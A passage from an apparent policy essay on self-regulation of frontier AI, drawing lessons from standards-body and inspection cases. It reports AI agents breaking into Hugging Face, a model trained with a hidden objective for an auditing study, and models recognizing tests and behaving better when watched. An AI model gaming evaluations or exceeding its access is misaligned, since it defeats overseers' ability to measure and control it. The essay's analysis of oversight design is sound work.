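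Supporters of the various plans say the threshold will exempt smaller companies. Hassabis would exempt all non-frontier models, such as those from startups and universities. Representative Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* that the bill covers only a "handful of companies," not startups.

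A frontier threshold exempts most startups today, but whether it continues to do so depends on how "frontier" is defined. If it means the most capable models of the moment, the threshold rises every year and small developers stay exempt, but a startup in 2029 could freely release a model as dangerous as the ones that worry the labs now. If it means able to help with a bioweapon, the threshold stays fixed and small developers will eventually cross it as costs fall. Only the second definition fits the safety argument, and Google's proposed capability standard uses it. Anyone who adopts it should stop promising that small companies will be exempt and should plan to pay for some of those companies' testing.

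### Project Glasswing

All of these proposals concern companies that want to sell a model, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic decided not to release one publicly because it feared that criminals or hostile states would use it to cripple critical infrastructure. The new model, Claude Mythos, had found thousands of security flaws in a single day, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could carry out a cyberattack without human help. Through a consortium called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let more than 40 companies that maintain important parts of the internet, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities.

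Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, warned that the consortium could become a front for a cartel. Google could repair its browser before the model became widely available, while its smaller competitors could not. The consortium included the security company CrowdStrike but no smaller security companies, and it did not include Meta, Oracle or OpenAI. Singh found no clear account of how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. She also noted that OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a much weaker model, as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms never occurred.

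The GPT-2 comparison is not very persuasive, because the owners of working software can confirm its flaws. The membership list also doesn't look like an attempt to shut out Anthropic's competitors, since it includes Google, one of the biggest. Singh's point about the head start is stronger, because it would hold even if Anthropic had chosen every member purely on security grounds.

Excluding smaller companies is also partly a safety problem. If a small browser maker cannot use the model to find flaws in its own browser, its users are exposed once attackers get a similar model. Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, because each additional company with the model creates another opportunity for theft or misuse. That reason doesn't apply to telling an outside company about flaws in its own product. A consortium could keep the model among 40 members and still check nonmembers' software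 and send them the results privately. It could also publish its criteria for joining and a date for reviewing the restriction. Smaller rivals would then lose much less, with almost no benefit to attackers.

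## Writing the standard: who votes and what the rules leave out

Private standards bodies usually follow much the same steps to set rules for their members. Someone proposes a rule, a committee of specialists examines it, a wider group votes, the losers can appeal, and the body revises the standard every few years.

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code, the main American rulebook for wiring buildings. In 1980, a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting could add a proposal to the Code once a professional panel had approved it, though the losers could appeal to the board of directors. The association had more than 31,500 members, from manufacturers to firefighters, and revised the Code every three years, according to Casebriefs' *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* Many state and local governments routinely made the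 Code law, and insurers, testing laboratories and electrical inspectors relied on it too, so a private vote could decide what an electrician was able to install.

### Hydrolevel's fuel cutoff

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode, so it has a device that cuts off the fuel before that happens. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the American market for these cutoffs for decades when Hydrolevel entered it in the mid-1960s with a version that included a time delay. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an M&M customer for several years, switched to Hydrolevel.

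M&M could respond by influencing how the boiler code was interpreted, rather than by improving its product or lowering its price. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the code, which 46 states had adopted. An M&M vice president, John James, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the section on cutoffs. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes how James met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and how the two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. They worded the letter to get the answer no.

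Another M&M vice president signed the letter. ASME's staff secretary routinely passed it to Hardin, who had helped write it. Hardin treated his answer as "unofficial," so he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. The secretary signed the answer without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

According to the answer, a device with a time delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That is wrong if the device is mounted high enough. If the water falls one centimeter every ten seconds and the device waits thirty seconds, mounting it three centimeters higher gives the same protection. But M&M's salesmen could now tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the ASME code.

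Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which voted to confirm the first part of Hardin's answer. ASME's main boiler committee told Hydrolevel in June 1972 that the code allowed time delays, but its letter ended with a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. ASME investigated internally in 1974 and concluded that everyone had acted properly, but it did not discover James's role in the original letter. His role became public the next year, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

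Hydrolevel sued, but it went out of business before the trial and sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for salvage value. It won, and the Supreme Court held ASME liable even though James and Hardin had not acted for ASME's benefit. The Court reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible. The case eventually settled for $4.75 million.

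Interpreting the standard was enough to damage Hydrolevel, without changing the text or winning a vote. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) uses the case as a warning, but argues that people with commercial interests can ethically write standards if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses those interests. The committee never saw Hardin's first answer, so balance would not have stopped it. A rule against answering questions that one helped write, or questions about a competitor's product, might have prevented it.

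### Steel and plastic conduit

The Code allowed electricians to run wires through steel conduit (protective pipe). Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the NFPA to allow plastic as well, and a professional panel approved the proposal. Before the 1980 annual meeting, Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, agreed with other steel companies and their sales agents to fill the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote no. The proposal lost, and the board rejected Indian Head's appeal.

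A small group of new members can reverse a vote when few existing members attend. Suppose 800 of the 31,500 members came to the meeting and favored plastic by 450 to 350. If 101 new members, about a third of one percent of the membership, voted against it, the result would be reversed.

Allied Tube had followed the NFPA's rules, and it argued that antitrust law protected it as it protects people who lobby a legislature, because so many governments adopted the Code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). A private association whose members have economic reasons to restrain competition is not a legislature, and it cannot excuse its members' conduct merely by adopting rules that have no safeguards against bias.

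Members still vote at the NFPA's annual meeting, but a transcript from NFPA (2024) shows that the result is now only a recommendation to a Standards Council, which also considers the rest of the record. Industries still organize their voters. NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026) told the fire sprinkler industry's representatives which way to vote in June, and noted that more than 90 of the association's members and staff sat on NFPA technical committees. Some of this is useful, because sprinkler companies know their subject well. It also differs from recruiting strangers to vote once, but a small trade that can't fill 90 committee places may not be reassured by the difference.

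### The smog-control case

Hydrolevel and Indian Head each knew they had lost business and could sue. But if competitors agree not to make their products safer than a common level, they harm members of the public, who may never learn that the products could have been safer.

In the early 1960s, American carmakers had a device that reduced smog by piping unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine to be burned. It cost the buyer $5 to $10. The health secretary, Abe Ribicoff, demanded it on all 1964 models and threatened legislation. The companies decided to install it on all 1963 models, which TIME's *Autos* described as going "one better."

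In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to delay installing pollution controls. Fifteen states gave more detail in State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). They alleged that the companies could have installed one such device nationally on 1962 models, and that at least some were willing to, but that all agreed in 1961 to delay installing it outside California. They also alleged an agreement to install pollution controls only on uniform dates and to restrict publicity about research.

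The companies also allegedly appraised outsiders' patents together and required that if one of them obtained a license, the others would get equally good terms. Normally an inventor with a better device could get Ford and Chrysler to bid against each other, but under this arrangement neither would gain much by buying a license first.

There is a reasonable case for a common installation date. Someone who pays $10 for a cleaner car breathes the same air as everyone else, so a company that installs the device alone raises its prices and gains little. According to TIME's *Autos*, an article on the lawsuit, the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on pollution. Chrysler said the charges would discourage that cooperation.

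But individual decisions also give regulators information, because once one company installs a device, the others can no longer claim that it is impossible. The Justice Department alleged that auto executives had said exhaust controls were impossible for 1966 models, and that their companies installed them only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

The one-year delay is plausible but unproven, because no court decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury sat for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, and the companies settled in 1969 without admitting anything. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970) over the objections of states and cities, some of which wanted an admission they could use to claim damages. In 1976, an appeals court dismissed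 suits by 22 states and others, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from presenting a united front to regulators. The court relaxed these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators. The judgment still banned agreements to delay installation and agreements not to file individual statements. The ban on the latter kept a company free to tell regulators that it could do more than its competitors said was possible.

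### The diesel case

Many diesel cars clean nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that needs refilling. Using more of it can clean the exhaust better in some driving conditions, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. In June 2009 Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 kilometers between refills. For most manufacturers, this meant a tank of 8 to 10 liters.

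Those figures are based on a car using 0.8 to 1 liter of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometers, according to the European Commission's official Polish summary of the decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021). A car that used 1.5 liters would empty a 10-liter tank after about 6,700 kilometers. An agreement on tank size and range thus limits how much AdBlue a car can use, and therefore how well it can clean its exhaust. The companies also signaled to one another that they would not try to do better than the law required.

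The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel. All three acknowledged their involvement, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. The article also quotes the EU's competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, on how "legitimate technical cooperation went wrong."

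The companies never introduced a uniform tank, and the real tanks stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. This did not help their defense. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted Legal Territory* explains that the agreement was illegal whether or not they carried it out. The fines are therefore not evidence that the agreement made the air dirtier.

The diesel companies admitted their agreement, but nobody has shown that it delayed cleaner cars. The American carmakers allegedly had an agreement that did cause delay, though they never admitted it. Even with those gaps, the cases should worry anyone designing an AI safety body. In both, competitors had good technical reasons to meet, the subject was a harm to the public, and the companies could present what they agreed on as progress.

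### Floors and ceilings

The Commission's competition department told the companies in a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) that it saw no reason to investigate several other kinds of cooperation the diesel engineers had discussed. The companies could standardize the opening of the AdBlue tank so that any refill bottle would fit. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, since each remained free to demand more. They could also prepare a common position on future legislation, as long as they did not use it to coordinate what they sold.

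A common standard should therefore set a minimum that any company may exceed. Suppose AI developers agree to test each new model for at least thirty days. A developer that wants to test for sixty can still do so and publish the results, and regulators may then ask the others why they stopped at thirty. If the developers also tell one another that nobody plans to test for longer than thirty days, the minimum becomes a maximum in practice, even though the written rule is the same.

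The rule should state that members may exceed it, and members should not discuss their plans for doing so in meetings about the rule. They should also remain free to tell a regulator that the required minimum is too low. Companies could still share a new safety technique, because these provisions are meant only to keep them from agreeing not to use it.

### Choosing the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Thomas wants an AI body to have a similar independent majority of two or three seats. Member companies would elect the industry governors, because giving each company a seat would make the board too large. If fifteen developers each had a seat, for example, an independent majority of two would require 17 more governors, for a board of 32.

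Elections also make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly burdens its competitors, since its candidate needs other companies' votes. But if a simple majority fills each seat, three of five members voting together can choose every industry governor. Letting each member vote for only one candidate would give the other two a chance to elect a governor. Voting blocs are a realistic concern for SAFA because Google is an investor in Anthropic.

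Thomas proposes that a nominating committee with an independent majority put forward candidates for the independent seats. Each candidate would then need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. On a board of FINRA's size, that means at least 6 of the 10 industry governors and 7 of the 12 independent ones. The industry governors could not install a friendly candidate on their own, but a majority of them could block a candidate they distrust.

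The weakness is that five industry governors can block a candidate whom the other 17 support. If three independent seats became vacant and industry kept blocking replacements, it would have a ten-to-nine majority. Letting independent governors stay until the board approves their successors would remove most of industry's reason to block candidates.

Independent governors can also become less independent. Nguyen and colleagues call this "composition drift" and note that it is still a concern at FINRA despite the public majority. FINRA's test of independence is whether a governor has a material business relationship with an industry member. An AI body would have to decide whether that covers a professor whose laboratory receives free computing power from a developer, or a former employee who still owns shares.

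Nguyen and colleagues would go further, funding the writing of safety specifications entirely from outside the industry and reserving seats for public interest organizations and allied governments. Outside money would make the staff less dependent on the companies, but it would not have stopped James and Hardin, who got their power from their positions on the subcommittee.

### Drafting, comment and deadlines

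The board has less influence if someone else decides what it votes on. Under Thomas's plan, technical staff would draft the rules and the board would approve them, while developers would lend employees to the drafting committees to keep the committees' expertise current. Borrowing staff is probably necessary because so few people understand frontier models, but it would put a developer's employee in much the same position as James. The body should at least publish who worked on each draft and keep borrowed staff away from questions about their employer's competitors.

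Open comment helps because an excluded company can point out a bad rule before it takes effect. The body should also publish its interpretations, including informal ones. Hydrolevel lost months because ASME had sent its answer only to the company that asked.

These safeguards would have helped in different ways:

| Safeguard | Hydrolevel | Steel conduit | Smog and diesel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Little help with the first letter | Could have overturned the vote on appeal | Little help, because the companies could agree outside any vote |
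| Open comment and published answers | Would have exposed the letter early | The panel already supported plastic | Could have drawn in outside inventors |
| Freedom to exceed the rule | Not relevant | Not relevant | Addresses the main problem |
| Deadline for revision | Another chance to clarify the code | Another chance for plastic | Could have raised the minimum |

A company whose product the NFPA rejected could try again in the next edition three years later, but that would be a long wait in AI. Thomas expects a self-regulator without outside pressure to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let a supervising agency set deadlines for new rules and write the rules itself if the body failed to respond adequately. An unsupervised body would have to put deadlines in its own charter, perhaps with rules that expire unless the board renews them. But expiry is risky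 for a safety rule because members who dislike the rule need only wait. It would be safer to keep the old rule in force and require the board to explain publicly why it missed the deadline.

### Common standards for frontier AI

The Frontier Model Forum's shared guidance on testing and risk management is optional, so each developer decides in its own safety framework which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require.

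Under the 2025 versions of their frameworks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested models for listed dangerous capabilities and required stronger safeguards once a model reached a threshold, but their thresholds differed. For biological weapons, OpenAI's and Anthropic's threshold was roughly that a model could substantially help someone with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's was that a model would help actors with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale. A model could plausibly cross one threshold but not the other. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A common minimum standard would make that clause less necessary.

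The September 2026 commitments do not set such a floor, because each company sets its own minimum standards. Once the six companies meet, their minimums could converge on the strongest or on whatever the most reluctant company will accept. Outsiders could more easily tell which had happened if each company published its first version before the companies discussed them.

SAFA is supposed to write common standards, but less is known about who would vote on them than about who might run the organization. 李 reports that the working group is still designing the leadership structure. The founders have apparently not announced how many directors SAFA would have, who would elect them, or whether outsiders could comment on drafts.

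SAFA's planned job of spelling out what the labs' voluntary promises require may need the most protection. It is the same kind of work as interpreting the boiler code. If a developer asks whether a certain safeguard for open-weight models is good enough, an informal no could drive away a competitor's customers before SAFA's board has discussed the question.

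## Inspection: who tests, who pays and what is published

A safety standard protects people only if someone checks whether companies meet it. In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors, which gives inspectors who want to be rehired a reason to find few problems. This can make commercial auditors lenient, much as guild inspectors could be lenient because they lived among the weavers whose cloth they judged.

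### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state pollution board. The rules looked strict. The board certified auditors and could revoke their certification, each audit team could take on at most fifteen plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

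Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would usually have cost around $800 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had engineers from independent colleges repeat some of the readings. The engineers found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported roughly 85%. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, about 37%, fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 10% of the engineers' readings.

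The researchers and the pollution board then tried a different system at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

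False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms. The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

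The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, and the changes probably depended on one another. Central payment does little if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and a fee too low to cover the measurements would undermine random assignment. Duflo and colleagues also had an advantage that AI inspectors lack, because two people with the same instrument can measure the same chimney and compare results.

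### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that inspects itself well. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was at low power and escaped damage. Nobody warned the operators at Three Mile Island about the incident.

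In April the utilities formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response, according to a National Academies volume, and before the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission wanted a body of this kind, but no law or executive order created INPO, as Devanney points out.

INPO sends a team to each American plant about every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other plants and spends a couple of weeks watching people work. Devanney, a harsh critic of the federal nuclear regulator, thinks INPO did better because its inspectors were experienced operators who knew where to look.

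INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and shows the ratings to the utilities' chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know about it. Joseph Rees described this peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard study of INPO. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the ratings in setting premiums, and Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

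INPO also collects reports of failures and near misses from every plant and sends out the lessons, a service Three Mile Island's operators had needed. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the early 2000s. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* credits INPO's evaluations and training programs with a key role in the industry's improvement. They probably did play one, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), tightened its rules over the same period, and there was no similar American industry without an INPO to compare it with.

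The public sees almost none of this work, because INPO keeps its ratings and plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could refuse to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Confidentiality makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but INPO therefore gives outsiders very little assurance that plants are safe. Outsiders have to rely on the NRC, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down.

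INPO works alongside a federal regulator, the NRC, which people who want to copy INPO sometimes forget. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010). The commission also warned against putting the body under the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, but the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety there.

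### The hole at Davis-Besse

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near disaster at Davis-Besse, the same plant whose warning had failed to get through in the 1970s. In March 2002 workers found that boric acid from cracked nozzles had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water.

The acid had probably been eating into the lid for several years, long enough for more than one INPO visit. The NRC had known that plants of this type might have cracked nozzles and wanted the nozzles inspected by the end of 2001, but it let Davis-Besse keep running until February 2002. The plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal case over false statements to the NRC about its earlier inspections.

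A second inspector adds less protection if both rely on what the company tells them. An AI developer could show the same incomplete test records to its outside auditor and to the government, so at least one of them needs to be able to gather its own evidence.

### Why nuclear operators needed one another

Utilities accepted INPO's criticism because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, the owners of every other large reactor have to contribute. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and believes it explains why the industry founded INPO.

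The money alone was probably not enough. In 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, less than a utility could lose by leaving a large plant idle for a month. The owners had more reason to fear that a second accident at any plant would close plants everywhere. Several reactors with Three Mile Island's design had already had to shut down for changes.

Utilities also had little to lose by helping other plants, because most were local monopolies and states set their prices. An operator in Ohio would lose no customers by explaining to one in Pennsylvania how to fix a valve.

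AI developers depend on one another much less. They fear that one company's disaster would bring strict regulation on all of them, and perhaps a ban on some kinds of model. But they compete for the same customers, and a company that explains how it made its model safer may help a rival build a better product. A small accident at one company could send customers to its rivals. The developers have no common liability fund, and no insurer requires them to accept inspections.

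A law could make developers liable for one another's catastrophes. Suppose each of six developers had to pay $5 billion toward any catastrophe another caused, and a careless developer had a 2% chance of causing one each year. If inspections halved that chance, each of the other five would save an expected $50 million a year, which would give them a good reason to insist on strict inspectors. They would also have a reason to keep newcomers out, since they might have to pay for a new member's mistakes.

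INPO's peer visits would be harder to reproduce. Few developers would let a competitor's engineers watch their staff at work for two weeks, because the visitors could learn about unreleased products. Frontier AI therefore needs inspectors who know the technology as well as the developers do but work for none of them, and there are not many such people.

### Competing certifiers

A government could let several private inspectors compete instead of relying on one industry body. Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this for AI in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets." The government would set the level of safety it wanted and license private firms to check for it. Developers would have to hire one of these firms but could choose which.

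Fathom, an American nonprofit, has promoted a similar plan for licensed "independent verification organizations." SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits.

Competition would encourage inspectors to develop cheaper and better tests, and a startup that one certifier treated unfairly could go to another. But a careless developer could do the same after a fair rejection.

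Credit rating agencies, which Cohere's chief executive compared to the labs' plans, resemble competing certifiers even more closely, since the companies they rate usually choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency's ratings of securities built from bundles of debt. The staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than the more business-oriented staff who issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

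In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their ratings up front. That makes it harder for a company to pay only for a rating it likes, but the company still chooses the agency. A licensing system for AI could go further by assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. Verifiers could not then win business by being lenient, but they would also have less reason to work quickly or keep their fees low.

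Verifiers could still compete on accuracy if someone could measure it. A regulator might do this by planting a fault and checking whether the verifier finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams had access to the model's trained parameters and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model from outside, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams is a very small sample, but the exercise suggests that regulators could use such tests to license AI auditors, and that what auditors are allowed to see affects what they can find.

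### Who tests frontier models, and with what access

Frontier developers test their models before release, and the Commerce Department's testing center and private groups such as METR also test some of them. Until recently, these outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before it went on sale. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and a test of the model alone cannot assess those procedures.

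Apollo's example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tests of the final model could not have caught it, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to be one of the evaluators with deeper access, but the example is hard to rebut.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

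Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings before publication. It has a good reason to do so, since a full report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets. But readers cannot tell whether a removed finding would have helped attackers or embarrassed the company. METR could reduce that problem by stating how many findings it had to remove and on what grounds, and by showing the complete report to a government agency.

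OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding.

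Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center where some of those employees also have desks. Gyges thinks many of these ties would disqualify an accountant.

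The criticism of METR's authority is right, but its work can still be useful, because six skilled people with access to internal records may find problems that outsiders would not have known to look for. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a bad report, that would also be informative, provided METR was free to say so.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chose METR and can decline to invite it back. The table compares this arrangement with those of the other inspectors.

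| Inspector | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory and the pollution board |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | A random draw | A central fund | The factory and the pollution board |
| INPO | The industry, for every plant | All the plants | The plant, other chief executives and, in part, the NRC |
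| Typical credit rating agency | The company it rates | The company it rates | The public |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Traditionally donors | The public, after any redactions |

Anthropic states that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is the more awkward choice because it sells services built on Claude, the product it is evaluating. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but a report that frightened Claude's customers would also be bad for Accenture.

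Government testers do not need a developer's fees, but they face political pressure. Earlier accounts of SAFA call the Commerce Department's center CAISI, and it now appears as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Developers might hope for gentler treatment or fear harsher treatment, depending on their standing with the White House.

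### The auditors promised for December 31

By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the six companies that signed the White House accord, had named evaluators and linked them to the accord. The other four have apparently said less publicly about which evaluators they will use.

Even a good evaluator may not produce a good audit. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter requirements would probably bring it business, but the gaps are real. A developer could be audited by the same firm that designed its safety controls, or could agree on a scope so narrow that it leaves out the largest risks. Customers might then read a favorable report as approval of the whole system.

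Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, state in their reports what they left out, and submit to independent review. Desai also distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. METR is strong in the first area and a large accounting firm in the second, so a developer may well need both.

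The two fields have begun to combine. AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, recently announced a joint service that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests make sense for a product that changes this quickly. If insurers also charged companies with poor results more, AI companies would face a milder version of the pressure that helped INPO.

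If SAFA accredited auditors as planned, the companies under inspection would control the list of inspectors. They could leave out an auditor that often found problems, and every other auditor would notice. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and a candidate to be SAFA's scientific adviser, would have to leave METR or stay out of any decision about its accreditation.

Accrediting auditors would not be enough, even if SAFA did it fairly. Gujarat's old system had certified auditors, limits on their workload and compulsory rotation, and the auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. SAFA would do better to collect the audit fees from its members, assign accredited auditors itself, and send a second team to repeat part of each audit. It could do this without any new law. If members insisted on choosing their own auditors, outsiders would have good reason to doubt the results.

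### What a test can show

Even an honest auditor with full access can only test a small sample of what a model might do. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand such runs. If people use the model ten million times a day, that still allows for up to about ten thousand failures a day. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use.

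A model may notice when a test doesn't resemble ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The figure for people was 92%, but models have become much more capable since then.

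A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, testers will see misbehavior in only 1% of runs, a tenth of the real rate. Apollo Research lists models' ability to recognize tests among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Factories in Gujarat could similarly turn on their pollution controls for the day because they knew when the auditor was coming.

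It is hard to inspect a model unannounced if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or examine the model's internal workings for signs that it is treating a scenario as a test. Evaluators inside a company can also read records of what the model did when the company's own engineers used it for ordinary work. If it behaved worse there than in the tests, the tests were too easy to recognize. If it behaved equally well, the records are reassuring about common failures, but they are little evidence about an act so rare or so harmful that a developer would never see it in ordinary work.

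## Sanctions: what happens when a member breaks the rules

An audit that finds a dangerous shortcut changes little if the company can ignore it. Industry bodies are often reluctant to punish members because members pay the dues and can usually leave. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is the best-studied case of self-regulation without penalties, partly because federal law made American factories report their toxic emissions. Researchers could use those reports to compare members with nonmembers.

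### A "velvet glove"

The chemical industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the 1984 Bhopal disaster and a wider loss of public trust. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required every member to take part in the program.

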